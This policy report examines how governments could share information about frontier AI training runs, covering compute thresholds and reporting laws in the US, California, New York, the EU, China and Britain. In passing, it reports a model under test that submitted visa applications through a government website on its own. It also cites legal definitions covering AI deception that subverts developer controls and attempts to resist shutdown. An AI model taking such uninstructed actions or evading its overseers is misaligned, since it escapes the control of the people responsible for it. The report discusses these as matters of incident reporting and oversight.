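# Sharing information about the training of advanced AI models between governments

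## What can be reported about a training run, and how it reaches another government

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model from data. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford the largest runs. Since 2023, governments have begun asking these companies to notify them of such runs, in some places by law and in others through voluntary commitments. A company usually notifies its home government, meaning the government of the country where it is based. But a model built in one country soon has users in most others, and its misuse or failure can do harm there too. The information that can be reported about a run, and the way it reaches other governments, partly determine which of them should receive it and what developers and states would risk by sharing it.

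### The size of a training run

A model turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then fit the model to particular uses through further rounds of training, called post-training, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematical problems.

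The usual measure of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Most language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For models of the "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

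The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Computing a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Now take an invented run. An American developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, over 100 days:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has almost the same number of parameters as the model in the invented run but learned from 15 trillion tokens. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) puts its training compute at roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the invented run's. The invented run's length of 100 days is also realistic. A researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, wrote in a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that recent large runs often take up to 90 days.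 If the trend continues, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027.

The Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. The invented run lasts a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, so it needs about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. That takes about 28,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples. The two estimates use different facts, so an outsider who knows something about both can check one against the other.

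Governments use the size of a training run as a trigger for reporting mainly because the developer knows it in advance. A company has to reserve its chips before training starts, but no one can test the model until it exists. Size also combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure. Finally, a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which a legal duty applies, exempts nearly everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies are capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

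### What size leaves out

The same guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability. One reason is that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use. For example, OpenAI concentrated on post-training for GPT-5 and so needed less compute for the final run than it had spent on GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI adds that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

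*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement over whether thresholds should cover anything beyond pre-training. The European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. If these added a quarter to the invented developer's compute, its European figure would rise to 1.5 × 10^26. The Commission excludes failed experiments and safety tests. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, it also excludes the training of the larger model. This seems to me the largest gap, since a distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability while its own total stays small.

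The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent, so if a run is reported at 1.2 × 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26. A government with a threshold at 10^26 could not be sure that the run had crossed it.

Thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a developer could match the invented model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 4 × 10^24 after three. At the high end, the developer would need only 2 × 10^24 after one year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models directly, also reports a very wide range.

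*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a partial explanation, which is that measured progress depends heavily on model scale and on the starting point of the comparison. It extrapolates that two innovations that help more at larger scale could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If that is right, a developer working at small scale may gain much less each year than the headline rates suggest, and thresholds would become outdated more slowly than the high estimates imply.

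A training run is harder to detect when it is spread across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed training" for a run that one developer coordinates across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Such a run needs at least as much compute as one at a single site, so its size is just as informative. But a developer that wanted to avoid a compute threshold could split the work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run.

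*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough for a system of oversight on their own. That seems right, and it limits how useful a report about training can be to whoever receives it. A government can learn from the report that a model is coming, roughly when, and in what class, but it needs other information to learn what the model can do.

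### Five kinds of information

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating "information sharing" as one activity, as people often do. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, separates continuous exchange, which runs in many directions, from incident reporting, which follows a particular event and normally runs from a company to an authority. Exchange between governments needs a somewhat finer division, which the table applies to the invented run, with day 0 as the start of training and day 100 as the end.

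| Kind of information | What it is | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|
| Training notification | A report that a large run is planned, under way or finished, with its main particulars | Before day 0, with later updates |
| Evaluation results | Findings from tests of what the model can do, including dangerous tasks | From trial versions during training, but mostly after day 100 |
| Pre-release access | A chance for an outside body to test the model itself | Between day 100 and release |
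| Incident report | A report that the model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or acted outside its authorisation | At any time, including during internal use |
| Security details | How the developer protects the data centre and the weights against theft and sabotage | Before day 0 and throughout |

A training notification is a forecast, and it can be useful without describing how the model works. Evaluation results are closer to what a government wants to know, but the recipient has to trust whoever ran the tests, and even good tests are unreliable predictors of behaviour in real use. Pre-release access removes some of the need for that trust, but the government must have skilled staff and computers available at the right time. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that early notice of a run helps testers have capacity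 free when the run ends, so a notification can make later access more useful.

Incident reports depend on how "incident" is defined. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if the definition is too broad, serious cases become hard to pick out from trivial ones.

Security details call for the most caution because they can help an attacker copy the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Belfield suggests that a company tell the public only whether its security is sufficient and give the details to trusted actors such as its home government. It is harder to decide what to tell a foreign government, since it may be one of the attackers that the defences are meant to stop.

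Companies in the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. None of these categories covers the plan for a training run as such.

### Why another government would want to know

Belfield writes mostly about the developer's own government, but his argument about preparation applies equally to other governments. A state that first hears of a powerful model from a company's announcement has to improvise. If it were notified of the hypothetical run, it would have 100 days, plus whatever time passes before release, to strengthen its cyber defences, brief its police and think about schools and retraining.

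Some of the harm would also come from abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A victim's government has no authority over a developer's data centre in another country.

A rival of the home state may also want assurance that the home state is doing what it says and no more. A notification gives only limited assurance of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying reported compute or establishing that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A recipient can still check a report for consistency, though this would not reveal an unreported run. For example, a claim of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would be inconsistent with running 200,000 H100 chips at full capacity on the job for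 that period.

### Four routes to a foreign government

The simplest route is **publication**. On day 0 the invented developer could announce that it had begun a run above 10^26 FLOP and expected to finish in about 100 days. The British, Chinese and Kenyan governments would all learn of it at the same time, without a treaty or a secure channel. Because every competitor would learn of it too, a public notice is likely to contain little detail. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in 2024, allow this. According to Belfield, the companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share fuller details with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

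A foreign authority can also impose **a duty to report under its own law**. The European Union does this to developers who place models on its market, wherever they are based. The invented run is twelve times the EU's reporting threshold. According to the European Commission, a developer should estimate its compute before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will reach the threshold. If the American developer settled its plan 60 days before day 0, it would have to give notice by 46 days before day 0. It would report the figure to two significant digits, 1.2 × 10^26, and explain the estimate. The EU does not need Washington's help to require this, but its leverage comes from its market, so a small country that a developer could leave without losing much business would find it harder to enforce such a duty.

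With **transfer by the home government**, an American developer reports once, to Washington, which decides what to share with other governments. It could give London the dates and the compute so that British testers can prepare, tell Beijing only that a run above 10^26 FLOP is under way, and keep the security details to itself. No other route lets the sender tailor the content so closely to each recipient. Washington could also attach an onward-sharing rule, such as forbidding London to pass anything on without American consent. However, the developer no longer chooses who receives its information. The route also fails if the home government never received a report or may not pass it on. The American executive order that required such reports was revoked by the next administration in January 2025, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts.

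Finally, states could send reports to **an international body**. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) describes how Robert Trager of Oxford University argued for an international reporting regime at the Seoul summit. Developers and compute providers, the companies that rent out chips, would both report to it. Trager wanted the regime to catch developers who spread a training run across borders to escape domestic rules.

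Suppose the invented developer rents 14,000 chips in each of two countries and sends half the tokens to each. Each provider then sees 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither country sees a run above 10^26. A body with both reports could add them up. Trager accepted that customers would worry about confidentiality and that states would want exceptions for national security, and he proposed that providers report only metadata where possible. That safeguard is in some tension with the purpose of the scheme, because the body would have no reason to connect the two jobs unless the metadata showed that they belonged to the same customer or the same model.

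## What reporting laws require and whether reports may go abroad

Five points of law determine whether a government has a report and may share it: who must report, above what threshold, when, to which body, and whether that body may give the report to a foreign government. In late 2026, the European Union was the only one of the four jurisdictions that matter most here to require developers to give notice of a large training run. The US government proposed such a duty in 2024 but later dropped it, and American law now deals mainly with incidents. Chinese rules focus on services offered to the public, and Britain relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

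### The American training rule that never took effect

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report regularly to the federal government. These are broadly trained models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping someone build a weapon. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a detailed rule. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024) that the rule would have covered American citizens and companies, and anyone in the United States, who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report.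 BIS thought at most fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds.

The developer of the invented 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run would have had to report it. Its 28,000 chips would not have required a separate report, since their combined peak speed of about 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second is below the 10^20 that BIS set for clusters. After receiving the report, BIS could have used the same channel to ask about the training, who owned the weights, the defences against theft and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

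Reports were to be quarterly, which is slow for this purpose. If the invented developer settled its plan 60 days before day 0, just after a quarter had ended, its next report could arrive about a month into the run. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that a quarterly schedule might also miss sudden breakthroughs. IAPS asked BIS to set criteria for sharing reports with other entities, and suggested that BIS might eventually act as a clearing house, sorting reports before passing them on. It wanted to involve evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies.

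Sending a report to a foreign government would have been harder. BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey industry for defence purposes. Under the act, officials may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence only if the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. The president could therefore have given the British government the dates of a training run, but would have had to justify doing so on defence grounds.

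President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. Nothing comparable has replaced it, so an American developer can now plan and complete a training run of any size without a federal duty to tell the government.

### California and New York

The state laws that followed kept the federal number but require different information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.2 × 10^26 for post-training exceeds the threshold. Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The definition does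 not depend on where the developer is based, so on its face it would cover a Chinese company too, though the state's attorney general would have to sue to collect a fine.

SB 53 defines its scope by training compute but doesn't require anyone to report a training run. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to state how much compute the training used or when it took place. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This is the closest the law comes to advance notice, since the summary may concern a model that nobody outside the company has seen. But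 it describes the risks rather than the training run, and a model has to exist before anyone can use it internally.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model counts even if no one is hurt, provided that the model used it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and that the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If foreign spies copied the invented model's weights on day 90 and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California as an incident.

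California law allows state officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. This clause does not cover the quarterly summaries, and the emergency office may only let staff with a specific need to know see them. The reports and summaries are both exempt from the state's public records law, so a foreign embassy could not obtain them through a records request.

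An incident report could still go abroad through the federal government. State officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they send it to federal officials, but SB 53 sets no conditions on what federal officials then do with it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for those officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. From 2027, the emergency office will also publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident information, which any government can read. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep a company anonymous.

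New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference in timing is the deadline for reporting incidents, which Kodama and Chen (2026) give as 72 hours for New York in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the AI testing organisation METR.

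New York's clause on sharing is wider than California's. The text reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lets the office transmit both incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments "to other governmental entities at its discretion". The clause neither mentions foreign governments nor plainly excludes them. A cautious office would probably read it as covering only American bodies. The US Constitution leaves foreign relations largely to the federal government and bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. The office might be able to defend an occasional warning to a foreign regulator, but a standing arrangement would be much harder to defend.

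The public version will not help foreign governments much. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office will issue an annual report from 2028 that will again anonymise incidents and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or national security.

### Federal commitments without legal force

At the federal level, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments and public pressure. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes a classified benchmark that determines which models qualify. A capability benchmark avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but because this one is classified, a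 foreign government could not work out from public information which American models qualified.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. When officials and companies met again on 3 December, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps should produce useful information inside the companies, but none of the deadlines is for a report to the government.

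On 9 October the White House made a more forceful demand, saying in a statement to the news site Axios that AI companies had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. A day earlier, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the White House called disclosing and remedying incidents a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

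The statement of 9 October came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had set up on 4 October. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This suggests that the statement had not already created a binding duty. The force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after it was set up, to make its recommendations.

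So the demand probably has political weight but little legal force. A company that ignored it would damage its relations with the US government, which buys its products and may soon regulate it. But the published account of the demand gives no deadline or definition of an incident, so the government receives only what the companies choose to disclose.

A definition appeared a week later, in guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent compromises the limits its operator has set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The guidance also covers near misses. The visa applications seem to fit this definition. They would probably not count in California,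 since no one was hurt and nothing in the published account suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. The guidance therefore has the broader definition, but companies are not required to follow it.

California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as a substitute for the state's incident rules if its reporting standards are at least equivalent. A developer that chooses the substitute need not send its reports to California at all, but it breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. New York would still require a copy at the same time as the federal authorities receive theirs, according to the text in IRMI.

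### Bills in Congress

A federal statute would settle more than any of these documents, and Congress had several drafts by the end of 2026. The most prominent is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists its main duties as incident reporting, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would find it hard to use this power well without knowing which training runs were under way, but Crowell & Moring does not list a duty to announce them.

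Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. The Commerce Department would designate models based on their capabilities, and the developers of those models would have seven days to report dangerous activity. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, reportable events include theft of weights, attempts to resist shutdown and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones. The theft on day 90 would therefore have to be reported to the US government, even if no one was hurt. Commerce could share reports with American intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The article doesn't mention any foreign recipients.

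Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, goes further in a policy framework that is not yet a bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she wants mechanisms for sharing information with allies and a secure channel to China for serious incidents that threaten either country. Hers is the only American proposal discussed here that would send information to foreign governments.

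None of these ideas was close to becoming law. By 17 September, not one of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of that month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

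The Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her co-author, Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January has to start again, and Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

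### The European duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act covers many more training runs because its threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Kodama and Chen explain that a company deploying a model above this threshold in the EU must meet the act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, grants a waiver. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission of a planned run and allows them to argue in the same notification that the model does not pose systemic risks despite its size. The Commission publishes a list of the models it has classified as posing such risks, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Other governments can therefore learn which models are classified this way, but not the details of how they were trained.

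A San Francisco company that intends to sell in Europe must tell the European Commission about a planned training run, but neither California nor the US federal government has a legal right to the same notice. Chinese developers that sell in Europe have the same duty. Releasing the weights for free does not remove it, because the act's exemptions for open models do not cover models with systemic risk. A developer could avoid the duty by leaving the European market, but a Chinese company with few European customers would lose much less by doing so than Google would.

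European incident reporting is also broader than California's. It rests partly on a code of practice signed by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta has not signed and has to show by other means that it complies with the act. Signatories have two days to tell the AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Kodama and Chen note that a breach includes the theft of weights. If the invented developer had signed the code and discovered the theft on day 90, it would have until day 95 to tell the AI Office. Enforcement began in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well companies comply.

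What Brussels may do with all this depends on Article 78 of the act. Its first paragraphs oblige the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and to request only the data they strictly need. Paragraph 5 then permits transfers abroad. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities of countries outside the EU under these conditions:

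- the exchange is necessary;
- it accords with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement, bilateral or multilateral, that guarantees adequate protection.

Article 78 does not require the consent of the developer or its home government. If a suitable arrangement were in place, the Commission could send the planned size and dates of the hypothetical American run to a Japanese regulator without asking the US government. Article 78 gives the clearest permission of any legal text in force to pass a training notification to another government. But it does not create the arrangement, and the Commission would have to negotiate one with each partner or group of partners.

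The term "regulatory authorities" is a further limit. The government bodies with the most expertise in testing frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). Neither is a regulator, so it is uncertain whether the Commission could send them confidential notifications under paragraph 5. China's internet regulator would easily meet this part of the test, but the need for an arrangement that Europeans would trust stands in the way.

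### Registration in China and limits on sending data out

China's regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs a registration system that applies at a much later stage of a model's development than the European one. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that a company does not offer to that public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The measures set no compute threshold, so even a very large training run need not be registered if it is for internal use, though a modest public chatbot may need to be.

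When officials inspect a service, the provider must also explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and how its algorithm works. The Chinese state therefore has wide powers to find out about a model after launch, and its informal influence over companies surely extends further. But the measures do not give it routine notice of a planned training run.

A second difficulty is that no single body is in charge. The CAC, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body) are among the bodies that share oversight, according to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The commerce ministry is responsible for rules on technology exports. A report about the size of a training run, the security of the weights and the model's dangerous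 abilities would concern most of these bodies, and a foreign government might not know which one to approach.

Chinese law also restricts what a company may send abroad. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. It is debatable whether the European Commission counts as such a body when it receives a notification, but the Commission can investigate and fine AI developers, so a careful Chinese company would probably seek approval first. Separate rules require a security review before companies export data that the state classes as important.

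These restrictions fall mainly on companies. Article 36 also provides for Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. Under the Interim Measures, officials must keep trade secrets confidential and may not pass them on unlawfully, but the leadership could still authorise a transfer. In practice, a report to a foreign government about an unpublished Chinese training run would therefore need Beijing's agreement, even if the developer wanted to send it directly.

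### British access by agreement

Britain has no statute that obliges a developer to announce a training run, report an incident or submit a frontier model for testing. UK AISI tests models with their developers' permission. It may share its findings with another government if the terms of access allow this, and the ordinary law on confidential information governs anything the terms don't cover. A developer can therefore set its own rule for sharing results, for example by letting UK AISI discuss them only with CAISI. Such a rule is quick to agree and easy to tailor, but a developer with something to hide can withhold access altogether.

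Most of the models British officials want to test come from abroad. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford's count of notable models released in 2025, which attributes 59 to American developers and one to a British developer. They put the annual budget of UK AISI at almost $90 million and that of its American counterpart, CAISI, at $15 million. Britain thus has more money for testing than the United States, but it has no legal claim on the models built there.

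### Whether Washington and Beijing collect enough to exchange

Trump and Xi Jinping apparently agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin question whether this step should come first. They argue that neither government can send anything useful through the channel until companies supply the information, which they do not do at present. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese state has the authority to demand information, but some agencies lack the technical skill to assess it. Many of the people with that skill work in private institutes that cannot compel a company to open its records.

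This is largely right as a description of the law, and even more so for training runs than for incidents. If the channel carried training notifications, neither government could count on getting them from its own companies. Each might learn more about the other's runs from the European Commission's published list.

The claim is too strong in one respect when applied to incidents, because Anthropic did tell Washington about the visa applications. California also has a mandatory system whose reports may go to the federal government. An exchange could begin with such material, but neither side could infer much from the other's silence. If Washington sent Beijing no reports for six months, Beijing could not tell whether there had been no incidents, or whether companies had withheld them or used a narrower definition. A legal duty to report, with a common definition, would make silence more informative,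 but only if someone could check compliance.

Lee and Hedlin propose that the US government make testing mandatory, either by making its current framework binding or through a law such as the FRONTIER Act. They say an industry body or government agency should choose and pay the auditors. They want the Chinese government to divide the work clearly, with the CAC setting the form of reports and technical bodies validating the tests. They also want companies, evaluators and agencies in China to have enough computing power for the tests.

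These reforms would give each government better information, but they would not settle whether it may share that information with the other. The FRONTIER Act could pass with a confidentiality clause as restrictive as California's, which would make it hard for Commerce to send even good reports to anyone abroad. Legislators would have to write permission to share into the law, as the EU did, ideally with separate terms for allies and rivals. The table shows the position in December 2026.

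| Legal basis | Who reports, and threshold | What and when | To which body | Transfer to a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule of 2024 (never final) | US persons training above 10^26 FLOP, or planning to within six months | Training plans, tests and security, every quarter | BIS | Only if the president found that secrecy was contrary to national defence |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Incidents within 15 days or 24 hours; internal risk summaries, normally every quarter | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to a suitable authority | Not among the listed recipients; incident reports may go to the federal government |
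| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly as in California | Incidents within 72 hours; internal risk summaries | Office in the Department of Financial Services | "Other governmental entities"; unclear whether this includes foreign ones |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies; no compute threshold | Internal controls and audits; no reporting duty | None | No rule |
| Demand of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies; no threshold | Security incidents; no published deadline | Federal government | No specific rule; general secrecy law applies |
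| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market, wherever based | Training notification within two weeks; incidents within 2 to 15 days | European Commission and its AI Office | Allowed to regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
| Chinese Interim Measures and Data Security Law | Providers of certain public AI services; no compute threshold | Security assessment and algorithm filing, around launch | CAC | Companies need approval to give data to foreign enforcement bodies; the state can authorise transfers |
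| United Kingdom | Developers that agree; no threshold | Access for testing, as agreed | UK AISI | Depends on the terms of access |

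## Frameworks for deciding who receives what

Where the law allows a report to go abroad, or doesn't address the question, someone still has to decide what to send and to whom. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide, two of which build on the phrase "trusted actors" in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit.

### Who counts as a trusted actor

Under Commitment VII of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, companies should share details they cannot publish with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The original signatories include the large American developers as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China.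 OpenAI would therefore share such details with the US government, and Zhipu with the Chinese government.

The word "including" lets a company treat other recipients, such as UK AISI or the European Commission, as trusted actors. But no foreign government is entitled to that status, and "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the company. The location of a company's headquarters is also a poor guide to which governments have a stake in a training run. If the developer of the hypothetical 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run rented its chips in Norway, the Norwegian government would not be entitled to the details, even though its police would have to deal with a break-in at the data centre.

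Two other commitments give foreign governments an indirect role. When companies assess risks, they should consider test results from their home governments and from other bodies those governments think appropriate. The US government could name UK AISI, for example. Companies also promised that their thresholds for intolerable risk should align with international agreements their home governments have joined. If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a common threshold, signatories in both countries would already have promised to take it into account.

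Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, and twelve companies had done so when METR compiled its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies could have named the trusted actors, but the examples researchers quote are vague or limited to one country's government. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) notes that Anthropic's policy at the time promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protection than the company's usual standard. Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "appropriate government authorities". That developer aims to inform them if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, and it decides what to include. The British government could not tell from this whether it would be told anything.

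### What a report before training could contain

Belfield starts from the companies' promise to assess risks "before and during training" and lists eight items they could report before a run begins. He discusses the benefit of reporting each item and why a company might want to keep it confidential.

| Item | Benefit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers, cyber agencies and public services can prepare | Competitors could infer release dates and costs, and change their own plans |
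| Expected compute | Governments learn whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Hints at costs and performance |
| Description of the training data | Shows, for example, whether the model will learn from biological sequences | Valuable to competitors; could provide evidence for copyright lawsuits |
| Expected capability and risk level | Governments can prepare for particular dangers | Hints at performance and costs |
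| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Reassures governments that the company is watching for surprises | Could point attackers to weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | Shows who is responsible and which threats the site faces | Reveals costs; could help attackers choose a target |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Shows whether the weights are safe and where the company needs help | Full details would help attackers |
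| Who will test the model, with what resources and time | Testers can prepare, and others can judge how thorough the tests will be | Low, because companies publish much of this later anyway |

The first four items are more useful together than separately because officials can check them against each other. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the amounts of compute and data used to train it. The duration of a run, its compute, the size of its dataset and the expected capability should therefore be roughly in proportion. If the invented developer reported 50 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but predicted a model no better than one trained with a third of the compute, officials would have good reason to ask why. A foreign government that received only the dates and the compute could not check this.

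Belfield doesn't expect the list to be a burden, since a company planning such an expensive training run already has all the information. He also sees little problem with competition law as long as companies publish the information or give it to governments. A private exchange among a few competitors would be riskier.

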